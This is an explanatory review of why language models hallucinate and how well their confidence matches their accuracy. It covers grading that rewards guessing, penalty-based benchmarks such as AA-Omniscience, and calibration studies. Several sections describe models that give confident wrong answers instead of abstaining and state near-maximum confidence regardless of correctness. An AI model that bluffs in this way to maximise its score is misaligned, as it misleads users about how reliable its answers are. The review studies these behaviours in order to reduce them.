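The default response may therefore differ between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to refuse by default unless a familiar name turns the refusal off, while Qwen3-1.7B appears to try to answer. Kazei found no single feature that marked an invented answer in Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing the model's internal state away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't change the answers that were already correct. This suggests that the push affected how the response began rather than what the model could recall.

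### Wrong answers that are highly probable

In the cases so far, such as the organ builder's, the wording was confident although the model's probability was spread over several answers. But sometimes the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, even when it can produce the right one in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is.

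In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it has the relevant knowledge. They started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at T = 0.5. They then added text before each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students were taking a test in which guessing was better than leaving a blank. With the added text, the model answered some of the questions wrongly, even with greedy decoding.

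The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most probable token, and by how well repeated samples agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers scored above that threshold.

In the version of the test with the child, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a first-token probability above the threshold, which was only 0.5 for that model. In the same test, about 20% of the post-trained model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. At T = 1, the software would draw such a token at least nine times in ten.

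These errors also recurred on the same questions. Of the questions that produced a high-certainty error with either the child or the students, 18% to 36% did so with both, depending on the model and the set of questions. Random selections from the models' errors overlapped by about 4% to 13%. These figures are based on the probability of the first token, but the other two measures also showed more overlap than chance.

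Simhi and colleagues chose prompts to provoke errors, so their figures do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. They also left out cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer and has never learned the right one. Those cases may matter more for rare facts.

In an experiment with ordinary trivia questions, a model often failed consistently. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 4B ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The model was right all ten times on 48% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. Only about 15% produced a mix of right and wrong answers. The model's stated confidence was almost always near the maximum.

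The organ builder's question would probably be in that small mixed group. At T = 0.7, his true birth year has a probability of about 0.26, so a model would miss it ten times in a row only about 5% of the time. On most of the questions that Gemma always got wrong, the right answer must have had a much lower probability. On some, one wrong answer may have dominated, like Gemma 2 9B's "BMW" for the maker of the Volvo bus. On others, the model may have spread its probability over many wrong answers and given a different one each time. Cacioli's counts of right and wrong answers do not distinguish between the two.

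## Why does training favour a guess over "I don't know"?

Suppose an exam question asks for the organ builder's birth year, and the right year gets one point while a wrong year or "I don't know" gets none. A well-calibrated model that answers 100 such questions with 24% confidence in each answer would get about 24 points, with no deduction for the 76 or so wrong answers. The same model would get no points if it answered "I don't know" every time.

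Kalai and colleagues prove that when a right answer scores 1 and errors and abstentions both score 0, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever the question or the model's probabilities. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Students bluff in written exams for the same reason, but they learn outside school that a confident mistake can be embarrassing, whereas developers judge language models mainly by exam-style tests.

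### How grading affects the model

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and they can use the same kind of grading as a reward in post-training. In a common form of this training, the model answers each question several times, and its answers become more probable if they scored above the average for that question and less probable if they scored below it.

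Suppose the model abstains on the organ builder half the time, gives the right birth year (1868) 9% of the time and gives a wrong year 41% of the time. The average score is 0.09. "I don't know" and wrong years both score 0, which is below average, so training makes both rarer and 1868 more common. Learning 1868 helps with only this question, but the model also abstains less on other obscure craftsmen, whose birth years it hasn't learned.

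If the model lost three points for a wrong year, the average score would be 0.09 − 1.23, or −1.14. "I don't know" would then score well above average, and training would make it more common.

Kalai and colleagues inferred this pressure to guess from how answers are graded, but did not train models to test it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *TruthRL* by training models with two different rewards. One scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the other scored it between a wrong answer and a right one. Models trained with the second reward hallucinated less.

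### The audit of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common this grading is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks mainly counted right answers and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user solve the problem get 3 to 4 points, and fair replies with flaws such as hallucinations get 5 to 6. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, which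 gives a guess an extra chance of being marked right.

Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning, programming or following instructions. The audit therefore shows how common this grading is, but not how much it contributes to wrong birth years. HELM's full collection includes tests in which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, but its main leaderboard leaves them out.

This had changed only partly by late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index and scores abstaining higher than answering wrongly. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam makes up 10% and still counts only right answers.

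### A penalty that depends on confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best score by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. The table shows the expected score for naming the most probable birth year, assuming the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

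| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Organ builder (24% sure) | Composer (96% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.04 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.60 | 0.60 |

The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The model should abstain on the organ builder at every threshold above 0.24. At a threshold of 0.99, it should abstain even on the composer.

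Some national exams in India penalise errors, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues would also state the threshold in the question and apply the rule to the main benchmarks, not only to special tests of hallucination. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas hiding it favours a cautious model when the penalty is heavy and a bold one when it is light. Testers can check whether a model adjusts in this way by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. The model never has to give a percentage, so it avoids odd replies such as saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

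### Objections to the proposal

Any threshold is arbitrary. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does, and a wrong birth year does more harm in an encyclopedia than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that an arbitrary threshold still allows objective grading as long as the model is told the threshold. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out partial answers, such as "around 1870", but they argue that three categories are better than two.

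Penalties also favor a model that never answers, since it always scores 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, acknowledge this problem in their own test, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. They reply that even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. A heavier penalty would have made the problem worse. With three points off per error, the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, would have dropped from 4.8 to below −50, though it might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty.

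In some work, a failed attempt does little harm. Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, argues in the launch article *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in tasks such as programming. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, name the programming benchmark SWE-bench as a candidate for their rule. The two positions are compatible if the threshold can vary, because a low one suits a program that automatic tests will check before anyone uses it.

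Web search reduces the need to guess, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing about the organ builder.

The rule also relies on the model's own confidence, which is a harder problem. Simhi and colleagues found that models gave some wrong answers a high probability, and a threshold of 0.75 would let many of those through. The rule rewards a model for judging its own knowledge well but does not give it the ability to do so.

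### Training on facts the model does not know

Post-training can encourage guessing even without rewards. Developers fine-tune a base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. Suppose an annotator looks up the birth year of an obscure bell founder and writes it as the answer to one of these questions. The year is correct, but the base model may never have learned it. If it hasn't, the example teaches the model to respond to an unfamiliar name with a specific year.

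Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked PaLM 2-M, a Google model, each factual question many times, using both greedy decoding and random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer with either method. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

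The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its accuracy on questions outside the training set fell roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, accuracy was about 38% if training stopped early and about 26% if it continued until the model had learned nearly all of them. On the facts the model had known best, accuracy fell from about 96% to 56%. Training instead on facts the model already knew moderately well gave about 44%, and longer training did little harm.

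This experiment shows that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at using facts it learned earlier. It is less direct evidence that such training teaches a model to guess, because the model had no option to abstain. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested that more directly by changing the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions. When those questions came with ordinary answers, the model gave similar answers to other unfamiliar questions. When they came with "I don't know" instead, the model tended to give that answer on other unfamiliar subjects, while still answering familiar questions.

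Developers have since put this into practice. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta cites Gekhman and colleagues and adopts the principle that post-training should teach a model the limits of its knowledge rather than add to it. Meta generated questions from passages in the training data, had the model answer each several times, and trained it to refuse those it consistently got wrong. Not every developer seems to have achieved this, since Qwen3-14B rarely refused in Brzezinka's tests with real and invented names.

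### How much current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures guessing separately from knowledge. Its questions cover short, exact facts in 42 subjects, including law, medicine and software. One question is about the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. The models can't search and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

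Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' rule.

When the test launched in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the latest results, on a revised set of 3,000 questions. The table combines results from both versions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

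| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2026 | at most about 66% | 4% | at most 4 |

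Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set, so the rise in best accuracy from 39% to 79% probably understates progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly. That is 57% of the 21 it did not answer correctly, though rounding in the published scores means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

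Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy cannot be much above 66%, because with so few errors, a higher accuracy would have given it one of the three best net scores, all of which belong to Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings. Carbon's low hallucination rate is for medium reasoning. With high reasoning, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience within the Intelligence Index when Google released it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This ranking counts accuracy as well as the hallucination rate, so Carbon was not just refusing nearly everything. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported that Carbon nevertheless hallucinated more than its predecessor, Argon, on a test of factual knowledge.

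Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. At a threshold of 0.75, each error would lose three points, and Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43. Carbon would score higher than that if its own accuracy were above about 49%.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate of 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate leaves out every question that a model gets right, so it can rise simply because the model knows more.

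Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 90% of those right. That gives 72 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, so its hallucination rate is 8/28, or 29%. A later version answers 90 questions, also with 90% right. That gives 81 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, so its rate is 9/19, or 47%. The rate rises because the model abstains less often, even though its answers are just as reliable.

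This means that a model can lose points on the Intelligence Index by replacing an abstention with a right answer. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the Index, and the share of non-hallucinations has a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its Index score, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, replacing an abstention with a right answer could not lower a model's score.

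### Guessing and knowledge can change separately

Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids most of this problem. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. In the current version, LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small cannot have stored much specialist knowledge, but it usually abstains when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes in its June article on Claude Fable 5 that accuracy on the test closely follows size among open-weight models. Hallucination rates follow size much less consistently.

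Successive models from one developer give the best evidence that training can change how much a model guesses. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed nearly equal accuracies for that model and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 56% and 55%. But the newer model's net score of 33 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 49%. Google had nearly halved the rate, and it later fell to 4% with Gemini 4 Carbon.

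These comparisons do not show what Google changed. Meta published its method, so its result is easier to connect with a cause. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B to refuse questions it consistently got wrong, and at the benchmark's 2025 launch the model's hallucination rate was 51%, among the lowest. Artificial Analysis credits that low rate for the model's lead over larger Kimi K2 models in net score.

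A newer model can also guess more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, accuracy on the original version of the test rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, the new model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. This would count as progress on a benchmark that scores only right answers, but the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, did not change. If each error lost three points, Fable 5.1 would have scored nearly four points lower than Fable 5.

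Temperature is an unlikely explanation for differences this large. Artificial Analysis runs non-reasoning models at temperature 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another setting. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models, the net scores hardly changed between runs.

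## How well does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A user who asks for the organ builder's birth year can also ask the model how sure it is. The model might answer "1871" and add "90%", even though it gave 1871 a probability of only 0.24. It generates the percentage as text, the same way it generates a hedge, so the percentage doesn't have to match the probability.

Researchers therefore measure confidence in three ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, here 0.24. Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match, so if the model answers 1871 in three of ten replies, that answer has 30% agreement. Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase the model writes.

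For a one-token answer at T = 1, agreement between repeated samples estimates the token's probability. At lower temperatures, a model that favors the year 1871 repeats it more often, so agreement rises although the year is no more likely to be right. Reasoning before answering also distorts the token probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", that sentence biases the probability of C as the final answer.

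### Scoring confidence

Two scores are in common use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − z_i)²

where N is the number of answers, c_i is the confidence in answer i, and z_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Lower is better for both scores.

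Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets four right. Each right answer contributes a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, and each wrong one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 4.90, and the Brier score is the average, 0.49. The table compares this with two other ways of stating confidence in the same answers.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
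| 90% for every answer | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 40% for every answer | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% for the right answers, 10% for the wrong ones | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The model that always states 40% has a perfect ECE, but a user cannot tell from its percentages which four answers to trust. The model in the last row has a worse ECE but is far more useful. Many studies therefore add a third score, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 in the first two rows, no better than a coin toss, and 1 in the last.

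The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The loss used to train base models has the same property for the probabilities they assign to tokens, so training favors calibration.

### Token probabilities before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They compared the probability the models gave each answer's letter with how often that answer was right. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few example questions in the prompt.

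Calibration depended heavily on the question format. With lettered options, probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model that underuses "none of the above" when it is listed is unlikely to output "I don't know" unprompted when it should.

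OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration. It includes two graphs for a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely match its accuracy, while the post-trained model's probabilities match much less closely. The graphs use only the probabilities of the letters, so they don't show whether GPT-4 exaggerates when it states its confidence as a percentage. They also don't cover open questions, such as a person's birth year.

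Rewarding right answers can cause this change without making a model any worse at choosing answers. Suppose a base model gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4, and these match the chances that each is right. If it answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If it always answers B, it is right 60% of the time, so the reward pushes the probability of B toward 1. That probability still shows how often the model will answer B, but it no longer matches the 60% chance that B is right.

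Changing the temperature can undo much of this. Kadavath and colleagues found that one of their post-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. At that setting, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.71 and 0.29. The leading answer stays the same, so the correction improves only the confidence. The result also supports the idea that post-training can act like a lower temperature. The researchers caution that more intensive training with rewards might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can repair.

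More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. On average, accuracy rose from 68% in the base versions to 73% in the post-trained ones, while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Gemma 3 4B did worst, with its ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.42. Most of the increase in ECE appeared even without the formatting that marks a conversation, and adding that formatting made calibration slightly worse.

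Calibration also depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on example answers and a version trained further to favor answers that people or other models preferred. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. Training on examples uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it keeps the incentive to match probabilities to frequencies, while this form of preference training does not. The paper measures calibration over the meanings of sampled answers rather than over answer letters, and finds that base models are well calibrated by this measure too, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. So agreement among a base model's answers at T = 1 is, on average, a fair guide to accuracy, but the same agreement in an assistant may not be.

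### Asking the model to state its confidence

Post-training distorts a model's probabilities, and many providers don't reveal them, so researchers began asking assistants to state their confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got encouraging results from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2. They compared stated confidence with agreement over ten samples on trivia, science questions, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.

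| GPT-4 | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Stated confidence, best of four guesses | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the answer it gave the highest probability. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. Phrases such as "highly likely" worked about as well as numbers. The advantage of stated confidence was less consistent in Llama 2 and the first Claude model.

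A month later, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models on mathematics, law, ethics, common sense and similar tasks. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people do. The average ECE was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.63, so its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

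One result shows how a low expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064 because nearly all the answers were right, but its stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

The two studies also seem to conflict, since Tian and colleagues found agreement among a model's answers less well calibrated than its stated confidence, while Xiong and colleagues found it better calibrated. They used different tasks, and the comparison also depends on how the model is asked. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses lowered the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.18, slightly below the 0.19 for agreement among five answers, though agreement still separated right from wrong answers better.

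A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with the same possible answer, placed either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared in the model's reply, and confidence expressed in words rose by 27 points on a 100-point scale. This resembles Tsui's finding that models correct an error less often when it is in their own text. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a percentage is easy to do, and it reduced the miscalibration in most cases but did not remove it.

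In small models, the stated percentage may carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. Cacioli reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B did so in 97.7% of its answers, but 57.2% of all its answers were right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its probabilities for the first token gave 0.70, and a classifier using its internal state reached 0.84. So the model had information about which answers were doubtful that its stated percentages did not reflect.

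### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Larger and newer models do better, but they still tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier questions about science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

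Questions in different sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test that varies only difficulty. A model is told a person's sex and a minimum age that the person reached. It then predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For predictions within 1 year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

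Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. From the hardest predictions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46, so confidence was too high for the hardest predictions and too low for the easiest.

Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their average ECE was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others, and their stated probabilities correlated with the true ones at 0.94 rather than 0.48. But this test involves uncertainty about the world, which a model can estimate from what it knows about lifespans. It has no comparable data on how reliably it remembers the birth years of organ builders.

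ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, included questions that are closer to that problem. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and ran the test three times at T = 1. A quarter of the questions concerned specific words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Another quarter were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest covered mathematics and spatial reasoning.

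A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Even a perfectly calibrated model can miss this baseline, because a random guesser is wrong three times in four, which makes its outcomes fairly predictable. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The last column below applies this calculation to the five models that missed the baseline and the two that scored best.

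| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

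By this comparison, only Flash-Lite's percentages were much less useful than a single fixed number. The other four models below the baseline gave percentages that were about as useful as a fixed number, or slightly better. The two best models' percentages clearly carried information about individual questions, and their scores matched that of a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question.

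Flash-Lite's results by type of question are also revealing. It was severely overconfident about words in books, but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions. It seems to have recognized a question that nobody could answer from memory, but not a question with a documented answer that it had failed to learn. The organ builder's birth year is of the second kind. (The prompt told the models that 25 means guessing, which probably made it easier to state low confidence than it would be in an ordinary conversation.)

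### Few results for rare facts

Very few studies break down confidence by how often a fact appears in training data or how well known its subject is. Badhe and colleagues write in their survey that confidence does not fall proportionally as facts become rarer and errors increase. But they link this to the log-linear law from the overshadowing experiments, which describes error rates rather than confidence.

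Ni and colleagues come closest to measuring the relationship. They asked models about films, songs and basketball players, using greedy decoding, and measured confidence as the average probability of each answer's tokens. Confidence averaged 0.765 for wrong answers, and the overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.356. The models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if it was well known or often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. In ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, the correlation between shared articles and confidence was 0.66, after controlling for the popularity of the song and of the answer.

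This link did not weaken between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but it largely disappeared for basketball players' birthplaces, probably because so few articles mention both the player and any given city. Adjusting the confidence using these popularity counts lowered the average confidence in wrong answers to 0.254 and the ECE to 0.050. The counts therefore contain information about reliability that the token probabilities lack.

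If 1871 is the birth year of a better-known organ builder, documents about him could make the model more confident in its answer about the obscure builder. But Ni and colleagues used older models and measured token probabilities, so their results do not show what percentages current models would state.

An experiment by Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggests why stated confidence might be least reliable where a model has the least information. They propose that a model with little information about a claim becomes suggestible, so that merely reading the claim leads it to rate the claim as more likely. For example, a model that cannot identify Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

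To test this, they had Qwen3-8B propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. They then asked it about each answer separately and measured the probability that it would confirm the answer, adjusting for answers that meant the same thing. A coherent model's probabilities for a question should add up to no more than 1. The total often exceeded 1, and on average it was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. A wrong answer is only a rough sign that the model knows little, but the result fits the proposal.

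When a model's stated confidences in competing answers add up to more than 100%, dividing each by the total corrects the excess. If the model gives 60% each to 1871, 1868 and 1874, the total is 180%, and its adjusted confidence in 1871 is 33%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin average this figure with how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Compared with the best existing method in each case, the combination reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.08 on ordinary trivia and 0.09 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

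### How a good average can hide the problem

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be severely overconfident about rare facts. Suppose a test has 80 questions about famous people, of which a model gets 76 right, and 20 about obscure people, of which it gets 4 right. If it states 80% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, because it gets 80 of the 100 questions right. But it is underconfident by 15 percentage points about the famous people and overconfident by 60 about the obscure ones.

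A model's calibration therefore depends on the questions it is asked. If a historian of organ building asks this model only about obscure craftsmen, each answer will have a stated confidence of 80%, but only 20% of the answers will be right. She could not have learned this from the published ECE, because most of the test questions were about other people.

Splitting the answers into ten bins does not prevent this. A bin can mix answers about famous people that are right more often than the model's stated confidence with answers about obscure people that are right less often, so the two errors cancel. A tester has to sort the questions by something other than confidence, such as the number of documents that mention the subject. Such a test would likely find overconfidence because of the hard-easy effect, since rare facts are hard for models. But rarity is not the only source of difficulty,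 as the law school puzzles were hard for reasons unrelated to document counts.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train models to state better percentages. In 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence c after its answer and receives the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

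If a model has a 24% chance of being right about the organ builder but states 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.38. Stating 24% raises the expected reward to 0.06, the maximum for that answer. In general, the maximum expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model still does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating that probability accurately. Abstaining is never better if it earns zero. This reward therefore encourages the model to guess and report low confidence, whereas the penalty with a confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose encourages it to say "I don't know".

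In practice, the gains were narrower than the formula suggests. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on mathematics problems. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve, because training shifted its average stated confidence without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

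The researchers attribute this to how the model responded before reward training. Fewer than 5% of the responses from Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50%. Reward training can reinforce only what a model produces, so if a model almost never writes "20%", training has almost no chance to reinforce that answer, even when it would have received a higher reward.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reward-based training. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the percentage of the 50 that were right and that response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20% were right, a right response gets a target of 60% and a wrong one 10%, so the average target over all 50 responses is 20%. The training set contains equally many responses for each target, so it covers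 the whole range of percentages. The model learns only the low confidence from wrong responses, not their reasoning. Across 16 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, this step reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for five reward-based methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

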